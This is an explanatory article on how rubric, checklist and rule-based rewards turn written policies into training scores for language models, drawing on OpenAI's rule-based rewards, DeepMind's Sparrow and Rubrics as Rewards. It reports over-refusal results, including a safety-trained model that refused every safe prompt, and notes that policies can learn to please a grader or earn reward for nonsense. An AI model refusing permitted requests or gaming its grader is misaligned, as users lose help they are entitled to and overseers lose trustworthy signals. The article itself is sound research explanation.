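# Rubric, Checklist and Rule-Based Rewards for Language Models: Separating Judgments from Weights

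## What does it mean to separate judgments from weights?

Rubric-based scoring grades a language model's answer by asking many small questions about it instead of one large one. A second language model reads the answer and decides, for example, whether it contains an apology or names the right diagnosis. A formula then adds the results into one score, giving some questions more weight than others. Developers use these scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them.

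The small questions and the weights that set how much each one counts are separate parts of the design. A hospital could write the questions and let a statistician set the weights, or later double one weight without changing any question. Most of the arguments for the method, and many against it, depend on how far the two can be kept separate in practice.

### How a score trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good conversations. Human annotators then compare responses to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any response a number called the reward. Finally, the first model writes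 new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The first model is called the policy, which here does not mean a set of written rules.

Developers can also get the number by giving each response to a general-purpose language model, along with written instructions for judging it. This model is the grader, which some papers call the judge or the verifier.

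A common algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, each response i gets a reward rᵢ, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

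Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning its reward was above the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training limits how much any single update can gain from changing a response's probability, and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses.

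Dividing by the standard deviation has two side effects. If all responses in a group score the same, the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that when nearly all responses to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. If eight of sixteen responses are correct, each response gets an advantage of plus or minus 1. If fifteen are correct, the one wrong response gets about −3.9.

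The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within a group, so adding 3 to every reward for a prompt, or multiplying them all by 10, leaves the advantages unchanged (apart from the effect of the small constant in the formula). In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. However many questions the grader answers, the results are combined into one number before the policy is updated, so people can read the separate answers but the training algorithm never uses them separately.

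### One overall score, or a weighted sum

A grader's simplest task is to give a response a holistic score, meaning one overall rating. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, uses this as a baseline. The grader sees the prompt and the response and gives a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. A 6 could mean that the response was correct but rude, or charming but wrong, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

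The alternative is a sum:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each narrow question or statement is an item. The verdict sᵢ is the grader's answer on item i, which is 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability or rating in between. The weight wᵢ is a number that sets how much the item counts. A rubric is a list of items, usually with weights, and a checklist is a rubric made only of yes-or-no items.

Gunjal and colleagues divide the weighted sum by the total of the weights, so a perfect response scores 1 whether its rubric has seven items or twenty. This division hardly matters under GRPO, because it rescales the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same factor. Mu and colleagues add their weighted sum to the score of an ordinary reward model, so the scale matters a great deal. If the weights were too small, the reward model's score would outweigh the rubric's.

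A holistic score has weights too, but they are unstated. Psychologists have been recovering such weights from human experts for decades by fitting a weighted sum to the experts' overall ratings. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, recount an early case from 1955 in which ten clinicians estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests. A linear formula fitted to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted the same clinician's judgments of 39 others with a median correlation of 0.85. The formulas also showed that some clinicians relied on signs that had no bearing on intelligence and ignored ones that did. So an overall impression may behave much like a weighted sum, with weights that the person judging has never seen written down and might not defend.

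### The same verdicts, two different winners

Suppose a user describes some symptoms and asks what is wrong. The rubric has three items, and two responses come back.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct diagnosis | yes | no |
| Cites a source | no | yes |
| Is brief | no | yes |
| Score with weights 5, 1, 1 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| Score with equal weights | 1/3 | 2/3 |

With weights of 5, 1 and 1, response A wins easily. With equal weights, B wins, even though it got the diagnosis wrong or left it out. The grader's six verdicts are the same in both cases, so anyone who objects to the second result is objecting to the weights, and a more accurate grader would not help.

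A beats B whenever the weight on the diagnosis exceeds the other two weights combined, so a weight of 3 or 50 would give the same winner as 5. Weights also don't matter when one response is at least as good as another on every item. In training, if GRPO compares A and B with a response C that fails all three items and a response D that meets them all, weights of 5, 1 and 1 give advantages of about +1.30 for D, +0.56 for A, −0.56 for B and −1.30 for C. Equal weights barely change the advantages for D and C (+1.34 and −1.34), but A drops to −0.45 and B rises to +0.45. Equal weights would therefore train the policy away from long, unsourced answers with the right diagnosis and toward short, sourced ones without it.

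### Four decisions

Anyone who builds such a score must decide who writes the items, who answers them, who sets the weights, and how to combine the verdicts and weights into one number.

Whoever writes the rubric's items sets some priorities before anyone assigns a weight, because leaving an item out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The rubric above has no item for telling the user to go to an emergency room, so a response that does so gets no credit for it. Researchers can write the items from an organization's written policy, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, or a language model can draft them for each prompt, as in rubrics as rewards.

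A grader usually answers the items, though code can count words and a physician can check a diagnosis. Few items are purely factual. For "Is brief", someone has to decide how long is too long. If the item's author doesn't, the grader will, so a little of the weighing still happens during judging.

People can set weights directly, for example by labeling one item "essential" and another "optional" and attaching a number to each label. Developers can also take responses whose proper ranking they already know and fit weights that reproduce it. Fitted weights still depend on a human choice, since someone had to decide on the ranking.

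In explicit aggregation, a formula such as the sum above combines separate verdicts into a score. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric, including any labels of importance, and gives one overall score. People can still read the items, but they can't recompute the score from its parts, and the grader may follow the stated weights closely or loosely. When a grader gives a holistic score with no rubric, it makes all four decisions at once, possibly differently for each response.

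### Bullets in Denver

This division of work is older than language models. In 1974 the police in Denver, Colorado, wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, arguing that the old bullets too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets were outlawed "dum-dums" that caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman intervened in the dispute and described it in "Science, Values, and Human Judgment" (1976).

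In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) recounts that the two camps argued for and against particular bullets, and so kept confusing what a bullet should do with what a given bullet does. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered to them, and they named three: the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. Combining the ratings identified a bullet that was more effective at stopping people and less likely to injure them badly than the standard one. It was also less likely to cause injury than the one the police had asked for. The city council accepted it.

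People usually take from Denver the principle that officials should answer for values and experts for facts. Dhami and Mumpower report that Adelman drew this distinction in 1988 and added a third kind of judgment, which integrates the other two into a decision. In 1974, however, the policymakers chose the qualities but could not agree on weights, and the psychologists suggested equal ones. The method worked without the officials ever settling their priorities. Part of the reason may be that the experts' ratings had already narrowed the choice. A footnote by Dawes says that only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to some other bullet, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

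### Why split the score at all?

The first reason to separate judgments from weights is accuracy. Mu and colleagues report that language models classify more accurately when given a specific task, such as deciding whether a text contains an apology, than when asked to rate a response against a long written policy. Dawes makes a related claim about people, that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". He cites a 1972 study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the coded features predicted survival once a regression had combined them. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the regression's weights were fitted to survival data and the doctors' ratings were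 not. Still, the doctors evidently noticed features that mattered and lost that information when they reduced each case to a single rating.

Whether graders resemble those doctors has to be tested, and at least one result suggests they may not. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall results with implicit aggregation, in which the grader combines the criteria into a score itself. Narrow questions may help a grader even if a fixed formula for adding up the answers does not.

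A second reason to separate judgments from weights is that it makes scores easier to inspect. If a response scores 2/7, anyone can see that it failed the diagnosis item. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a transparent alternative to opaque reward models, but concede that fixed weighted sums can be brittle and hard to tune. Inspection directly shows only how the grader answered each item. To check whether those answers are right, someone still has to read the response, and for a medical question that person needs to know medicine.

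A rubric is also easier to revise than a set of human comparisons, which are expensive to collect and go out of date when the rules change. In Mu and colleagues' work, some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other regions. Correcting that preference often means relabeling the old data or collecting new data. With a rubric, developers could rewrite one item and run the grader again. Changing a weight takes even less work, because they only need to recompute the total from the stored verdicts. Either change saves labeling, but a policy already trained on the old score would still need retraining.

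The last and most politically important reason is control over priorities. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh style, and that weights are the way to ensure this. This assumes that an item's effective weight, meaning its real influence on the score, matches its assigned weight. In Denver the two probably differed, because the ballistics experts' ratings for the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates. Three equal weights therefore gave penetration roughly twice the influence of stopping power, which none of the policymakers had asked for.

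## How does a written policy become a rule-based reward?

A chatbot policy is written for people. It may forbid medical advice or call for polite refusals, and readers have to work out what that means in a particular conversation. Before developers can train a model on the policy, someone has to break it into questions with definite answers and turn the answers into a number. DeepMind did this in 2022 with people answering the questions. OpenAI later used a language model to answer them and fitted weights to the answers.

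### Sparrow: people judge one rule at a time

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot for factual questions. They wanted it to be helpful, correct and harmless, and broke those goals into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each rule had to be short and make sense on its own. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and recorded whether it did. The researchers collected 14,576 of these conversations.

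The Sparrow researchers used the raters' verdicts to train a model that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. They included the rule in the model's input, so one model could cover all 23 rules. Sparrow's reward in training was the score from an ordinary reward model plus the unweighted average of the rule scores, minus penalties for length and bad formatting. The rule against threats therefore nominally counted as much as the rule against repetition.

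Sparrow also used the rule scores when answering users. It wrote eight candidate responses and showed the one with the best combined score. For this step, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each rule was kept and took the nth root, where n is the number of rules. This is a little harsher on a single failure than averaging. A candidate that certainly keeps 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of keeping the last one gets 0.82, compared with 0.96 under a plain average, so both methods still give a high score to a response that almost certainly breaks a rule.

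Glaese and colleagues also tested whether narrow rules help human raters. They collected 1,078 conversations in which raters tried to make a chatbot break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. A classifier that read the individual rules ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only to flag harm.

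So specific rules helped both people and models, although 0.53 is not close agreement. But at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Training did not help with every rule. Sparrow still had problems with medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, and the researchers had collected less data on these, partly to protect raters from unpleasant material. They noted that developers could reweight the rules afterwards, though Sparrow's reward kept the plain average.

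### From two documents to 21 propositions

Mu and colleagues name Sparrow as the closest earlier work. They start from a content policy, which defines which requests are unsafe, and a behavior policy, which specifies how the model should answer each kind. Their example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and it allows three types of response. If someone asks the model to classify a hateful text, it should comply. If someone asks for malware, it should give a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that it can't help. If someone asks how to hurt themselves, it should give a soft refusal, with sympathy and a suggestion to seek help.

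The researchers then wrote 21 true-or-false statements about a response, which they call propositions. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, uses threatening language, or refers to a policy or law. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the type of response the behavior policy calls for. Encouraging the user to see a professional is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard refusal, where the policy asks for brevity.

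In Sparrow a rule was a single item. Here a rule says which combinations of propositions are better than others, and it sorts responses into five classes:

- ideal, with the desired behavior and no flaws
- minimum acceptable style, with the desired behavior but some imperfection of style
- unacceptable, meaning undesired but still logical and free of disallowed content
- illogical, meaning the response does not follow from the conversation
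- disallowed, meaning unsafe content appears somewhere in the response.

A judgmental refusal of a request for malware is unacceptable, for instance, and a response that supplies the malware is disallowed.

### What the grader contributes

For each proposition, the grader gets a prompt that describes the written policies, gives a few solved examples, and tells it to answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers use the probabilities the grader assigns to the two words, rather than the answer itself, to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true, so a "yes" that was only slightly more likely than "no" counts for less than one that was nearly certain.

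These probabilities are the first set of features, the numbers that go into a formula. The rest are the probabilities of the five classes. To get the probability that a response is ideal, the researchers multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescale so that the five classes add up to 1. If the grader gives 0.95 to the apology, 0.98 to the statement of inability and 0.90 to the absence of extra content, the product is about 0.84 before rescaling. Multiplying treats the propositions as independent, which isn't quite right, since responses that decline usually apologize too. In total, a hard refusal has 20 features, a soft refusal has 23 and a compliant answer has 18.

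Mu and colleagues chose a model fine-tuned only to be helpful as the grader, because it labeled disallowed content more precisely. They labeled every relevant proposition for 518 responses by hand, then rewrote the grader's prompts until it made fewer mistakes. Of these responses, 268 were to requests the model should comply with, 132 to requests that called for a hard refusal, and 118 to requests that called for a soft one.

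The grader's size mattered enormously. The table gives each grader's average accuracy over the propositions. The largest was similar in size to GPT-4.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 responses they had used for tuning, so the 93.6% average is probably slightly too high. Accuracy also varied between propositions. The large grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language, but a grader could come close to that by always answering "no" if few responses contain threats. The smallest grader scored 2.9% on the same proposition, presumably because it answered "yes" for nearly every response. The large grader did worst, at 82.9%, on whether a response fully complies with the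 request. This requires judging whether the answer is complete and accurate, which is much harder than recognizing an apology.

### Fitting the weights

Fitting the weights required responses with a known ranking, which a language model wrote. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals with randomly chosen faults such as judgmental language, and one response with the disallowed content. The written policy already determines how these four should rank, so nobody had to rank them. About 6,700 prompts produced nearly 27,000 responses.

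Automated filters checked that each response had the requested traits, and the model wrote a new response if any were missing. One filter was the rule-based grader itself, so responses that it misclassifies were more likely to be filtered out. This makes the fitting data somewhat easier to grade than what the policy will write in training.

The features then enter the total reward as a weighted sum:

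R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, and each φᵢ is a feature. The researchers trained this reward model only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data, so it has no particular reason to prefer a refusal. They choose the weights to minimize a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs of responses in which the written policy ranks one above the other:

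loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero if the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Otherwise, the loss grows with the shortfall.

Suppose a user asks for malware. One response properly refuses and the other supplies the code. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented example uses only two features, the probability that a response is ideal and the probability that it is disallowed.

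| | Proper refusal | Disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Probability of "ideal" | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "disallowed" | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Total with weights +1 and −2 | 1.06 | −0.39 |

With the reward model alone, the malware scores 1.5 and the refusal scores 0.2, so the loss is 1 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. With a weight of +1 on "ideal" and −2 on "disallowed", the refusal scores 0.2 + 0.90 − 0.04 = 1.06 and the malware scores 1.5 + 0.01 − 1.90 = −0.39. The refusal now scores 1.45 higher than the malware, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the loss is zero.

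Halving both weights would still rank the refusal first, but narrowly, at 0.63 against 0.555. The loss would be 0.925, so the fitting procedure would keep raising the weights. The right weights also depend on the reward model. If it had scored the malware 3.0 instead of 1.5, the original weights would give the refusal a total of 1.06 and the malware 1.11, ranking the malware first. A developer who replaces the reward model therefore has to check the weights again, even if the written policy and the grader stay the same.

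The fitting procedure also includes weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. Mu and colleagues used the strongest decay that did not increase ranking errors on held-out data. Together with the hinge loss, this favors weights just big enough to enforce the ranking without otherwise changing the reward model's preferences. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough.

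Developers can then test the total reward before any training by counting how often it ranks a flawed response above the ideal one. With the large grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for compliant answers. With the smallest grader, the rates were 5.2%, 23.2% and 32.7%. The smallest grader's accuracy was only 43.8%, yet the reward still ranked hard refusals correctly about 95% of the time. One likely reason is that the formula uses the grader's probabilities. If the grader assigns a probability of 0.9 to responses with a trait and 0.6 to those without it, every verdict is "yes", but the difference still helps to rank them.

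### Did training on it work?

The main experiment compared three models of the largest size, all trained with PPO. The first had only helpfulness data. The second also had safety data from human annotators, who rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward and was fine-tuned with the synthetic responses from the ideal class. Researchers on the team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. They judged 283 prompts to be safe and 70 to require a hard refusal.

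| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a low value in either pulls it down. The rule-based model has the best score, but its lead over the helpful-only model is 1.3 points and each figure has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8, so the lead could be luck. F1 also weights safety and willingness to answer equally, which is itself a value judgment. By that standard, training on the human safety data was worse than using no safety data. A developer who cares far more about preventing unsafe answers could pick the human-data model, which gave none.

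The models differed more clearly on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The helpful-only model avoided disallowed content 69.3% of the time, the rule-based model 96.0% and the human-data model 99.8%. The large grader judged the responses using the same propositions as in training, so its mistakes could favor the rule-based model. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, gave 85.7%, 95.2% and 98.8%, the same order with smaller gaps. The three models did about equally well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

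The first version of the human-data model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The annotators had been told to collect varied responses, but only about a third of the safe prompts had a low-rated refusal. The reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model gave unnecessary refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. The researchers found the problem only after a full training run and fixed it by replacing one response for each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50.

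A rule-based reward avoids this problem because the grader penalizes each unnecessary refusal the model writes. But the comparison is between a carefully tuned new method and one repaired version of the old method. More careful instructions to annotators might have narrowed the gap.

The synthetic examples account for part of the improvement. In experiments with medium-sized policies, fine-tuning on them and then training against the helpfulness reward model alone made responses somewhat safer. But the share of hard refusals in the ideal style fell from 56% after fine-tuning to zero after the reinforcement learning. When the rule-based reward was added to the reinforcement learning, the share rose to 77%.

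Adding the rule-based reward to overly cautious reward models also reduced unnecessary refusals, by 16 percentage points with the reward model trained on human safety data and by about 10 points with one trained on outdated safety data.

### Are fitted weights better than hand-set ones?

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave the ideal class 1, minimum acceptable style 1/3, the unacceptable and illogical classes −1/3, and disallowed content −1. They trained one model with these weights and another with the same weights multiplied by 10.

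In the appendix table of results, the headings of the safety and over-refusal columns appear to be swapped for most rows. As printed, the human-data model would rarely refuse safe requests and would often give unsafe answers, which contradicts the text and the results for the larger models. The text also describes the model with weights multiplied by 10 as about as safe as the human-data model and less prone to over-refusal, which fits the numbers only if the headings are swapped. Two rows, for models trained with outdated safety data, fit the text as printed. The table below uses the corrected headings. F1 is the same either way.

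| Medium-sized policy | Without unsafe content | Safe prompts not refused | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% | 85.7 |

Models trained with the fitted weights had only slightly higher F1 than those trained with the hand-set weights, and the difference is again about the size of the statistical error. The hand-set weights produced slightly safer models, but those models refused more safe requests. A team that preferred that balance could have skipped the fitting.

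The column for refusal style differs far more. The two hand-set models used the same relative weights and differed only in how large those weights were compared with the reward model's scores, yet one refused in the ideal style 2.9% of the time and the other 67.5%. With the smaller weights, an ideal refusal earns just two-thirds of a point more than one with minor faults, and the reward model can easily outweigh that by scoring the chattier version higher. Fitting therefore helps partly by setting a sensible scale, which people would have trouble guessing because it depends on the scores of a reward model they can't read directly.

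Besides the weights, the ratio of unsafe to safe prompts in training also shifted the balance between safety and willingness to answer. The style of soft refusals improved, without harming the other safety results, once the training mix contained about four times as many prompts that called for them. A developer who reads only the list of weights would miss priorities set through the prompt mix.

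### Why the method stays with refusals

Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behavior that explicit, easily judged propositions can describe. They give writing a good essay as an example of a task that would be much harder to describe this way.

The method requires that the grader can verify each proposition and that the propositions together determine which response is better. Refusals meet both requirements. For a hard refusal, the behavior policy specifies what the response should contain, so a response that apologizes, declines and stops is ideal by definition. By contrast, two essays could both have a thesis, cite evidence and avoid slang, and one could still be far better. The fitting data is also easier to generate for refusals, because prompting a language model to write a judgmental refusal is easier than prompting it to write an essay that is slightly less coherent than another.

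Even in the study, the rules did not measure the quality of a helpful answer. For safe requests they mainly discouraged refusals, and the reward model judged the rest. The researchers suggest the same division for essays, such as a rule against slang and human comparisons for overall coherence. Some of the 21 propositions already require more than detection, since someone has to decide what counts as judgmental. The researchers also warn that replacing human feedback with a model's verdicts can magnify the model's biases, and recommend measuring these biases and still using some human data.

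### Choosing the rules for each prompt

A fixed set of propositions suits a short written policy. With a hundred rules, most are irrelevant to any given conversation, and averaging the scores on all of them can let the irrelevant rules outweigh the one that matters. Suppose response B scores 0.5 worse than response A on a rule against encouraging crime and 0.01 better on each of 99 other rules. B gets the higher average, because its total gain of 0.99 is more than its loss of 0.5.

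Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, address this by picking five rules for each prompt and pair of responses. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A language model rated responses on every rule from 0 to 1. For each pair, they then gave every rule a score:

|ψᵢ(A) − ψᵢ(B)| + γ · sim(x, uᵢ)

Here ψᵢ is a response's rating on rule i, and sim measures how similar the rule's text, uᵢ, is to the prompt x. The constant γ sets how much relevance counts. The better response is the one with the higher unweighted average rating on the five highest-scoring rules. In the example above, if all the rules were equally relevant, B would now lose, because it trails by 0.5 on one of the five rules and leads by only 0.01 on each of the other four.

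Rating every pair of responses on all 100 rules would be slow, so Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict which five to use for each pair. This choice also sets the weights, since each of the five rules gets one-fifth and the other 95 get zero. Because the choice depends on both responses, the method cannot score a single response directly. Li and colleagues used the resulting preferences to train a reward model, starting from a strong existing one. The rules influence the policy only through this training, a step that Mu and colleagues deliberately skip to avoid losing detail.

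The new model scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. That was the highest score on the leaderboard in January 2025. The model it started from had scored 92.7%. Using five random rules for each pair of responses gave 93.3%, using the same five rules for every pair gave 92.9%, and using all 100 rules gave 93.9%. Letting GPT-4 choose the five rules gave 92.8%, so how the rules are chosen seems to matter.

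The total doesn't show a trade-off that also appeared in OpenAI's experiments. Accuracy on questions a model should decline rose from 77.2% to 91.2%, while accuracy on harmless questions that merely sound dangerous fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers used their method to relabel human preference data, probably because all the rules concern safety and none rewards answering a harmless question.

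Li and colleagues also offer a proof that the rules with the largest gaps carry the most information about which response is truly better. The result depends on reliable ratings, because a large grading error on one rule also produces a large gap, and the method would then select that rule.

### What came next

In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. A rule-based reward affects the model only through its scores during training. In the system card for its later reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes another use of the written policy, called deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about the safety policies while it works out its response.

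*AutoRule* (2025), which cites Mu and colleagues, automates the writing of rules by extracting them from a language model's chains of reasoning, then turns them into rewards. People then have to check the extracted rules instead of drafting their own.

Choosing the weights is still difficult. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for the safety training of reasoning models, adds three weighted terms to a basic safety reward. When one weight was four times as large as the other two, training became unstable and the final scores dropped. In the same work, giving the grader explicit scoring guidelines brought its scores closer to those of human annotators.

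## How do prompt-specific rubrics and checklists become rewards?

A short list of fixed propositions works for refusals because good refusals resemble one another, but good answers to medical questions differ enough that each question needs its own rubric. Paying experts to write thousands of rubrics is expensive, so most projects have a language model write them.

### From a reference answer to a reward

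Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 rubric items that a reader could check without outside knowledge. The model labeled each item essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics average about 7.5 items, close to the minimum.

In one example, a man who weighs 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too fast carries its own risks. This is a shortened version of the rubric, with the weight that the researchers attached to each label:

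| Item | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the blood values call for caution | Optional | 0.3 |
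| Warns about correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

With explicit aggregation, the score is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of items, and cⱼ is the verdict on item j, either 1 or 0. The weights in the example add up to 5.3. A response that meets everything except the explanation and the warning scores 3.7/5.3, or 0.70. A response that recommends the full 780 mEq could still get credit for the formula and the patient's values, for a score of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

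Implicit aggregation replaces the sum with a single judgment:

r = f(x, ŷ, d₁, …, dₖ)

Here f is the grader's rating of the response ŷ to the prompt x, given the descriptions d of all the items and their labels. It uses the same scale as the holistic score. The grader is told to consider the items "holistically", but not how much more an essential item should count than an optional one.

Rewarding a response for matching a known correct answer is the same as using a rubric with one item. If k is 1, the weight is 1, and the item is that the response matches the known answer, the explicit formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Developers already use this reward to train models on mathematics and code, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The same formula applies to longer rubrics, but the scores are less reliable when a language model has to judge whether an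 explanation is adequate than when a program compares two numbers exactly.

Rubrics also depend heavily on the reference answer. In one chemistry example, that answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, and only one of the rubric's seven items comes from it. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric included an important item that requires explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so a policy trained on this rubric would earn reward for explaining something that doesn't exist.

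### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They used about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. With an average of 7.5 items per rubric, the grader must give about 120 verdicts per prompt for explicit aggregation, compared with 16 ratings for implicit aggregation.

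The implicit version beat a direct 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points would count as 31%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned which responses this grader scores highly would do well on the test too. That can't easily explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the questions have known answers. A fixed rubric of four general items, such as correctness and brevity, did worse than question-specific rubrics.

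A smaller experiment compared ways of producing the rubric. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric versions used implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
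| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The weakest rubric version scored 32.0 and rating against a reference answer scored 31.7. This is practically a tie, so the table doesn't support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even the weakest version significantly surpasses rating against a reference answer. Scores did improve when the grader had something to compare the response with. Compared with direct rating, a reference answer added 7.8 points, a rubric written without one added 8.1, and a rubric written from one added 12.0. Model-written rubrics also did about as well as physicians' rubrics, which is surprising because HealthBench uses physicians' rubrics for its scores.

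These figures have no error bars, and differences of about a point may be noise. Rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from reference answers gave 35.9% here and 37.2% in another experiment that appears to use the same setup.

The other experiment removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, so there is no sign that the labels helped. But that gain is barely larger than the apparent noise, so I wouldn't conclude that they do harm.

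Which model wrote the rubrics mattered less than whether it had access to a reference answer. Rubrics that six models wrote without one led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics were the best, and those from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were slightly better than those from the 32-billion-parameter version.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the grader during training:

| Grader | Policy's score with rubrics | Policy's score with direct ratings |
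|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

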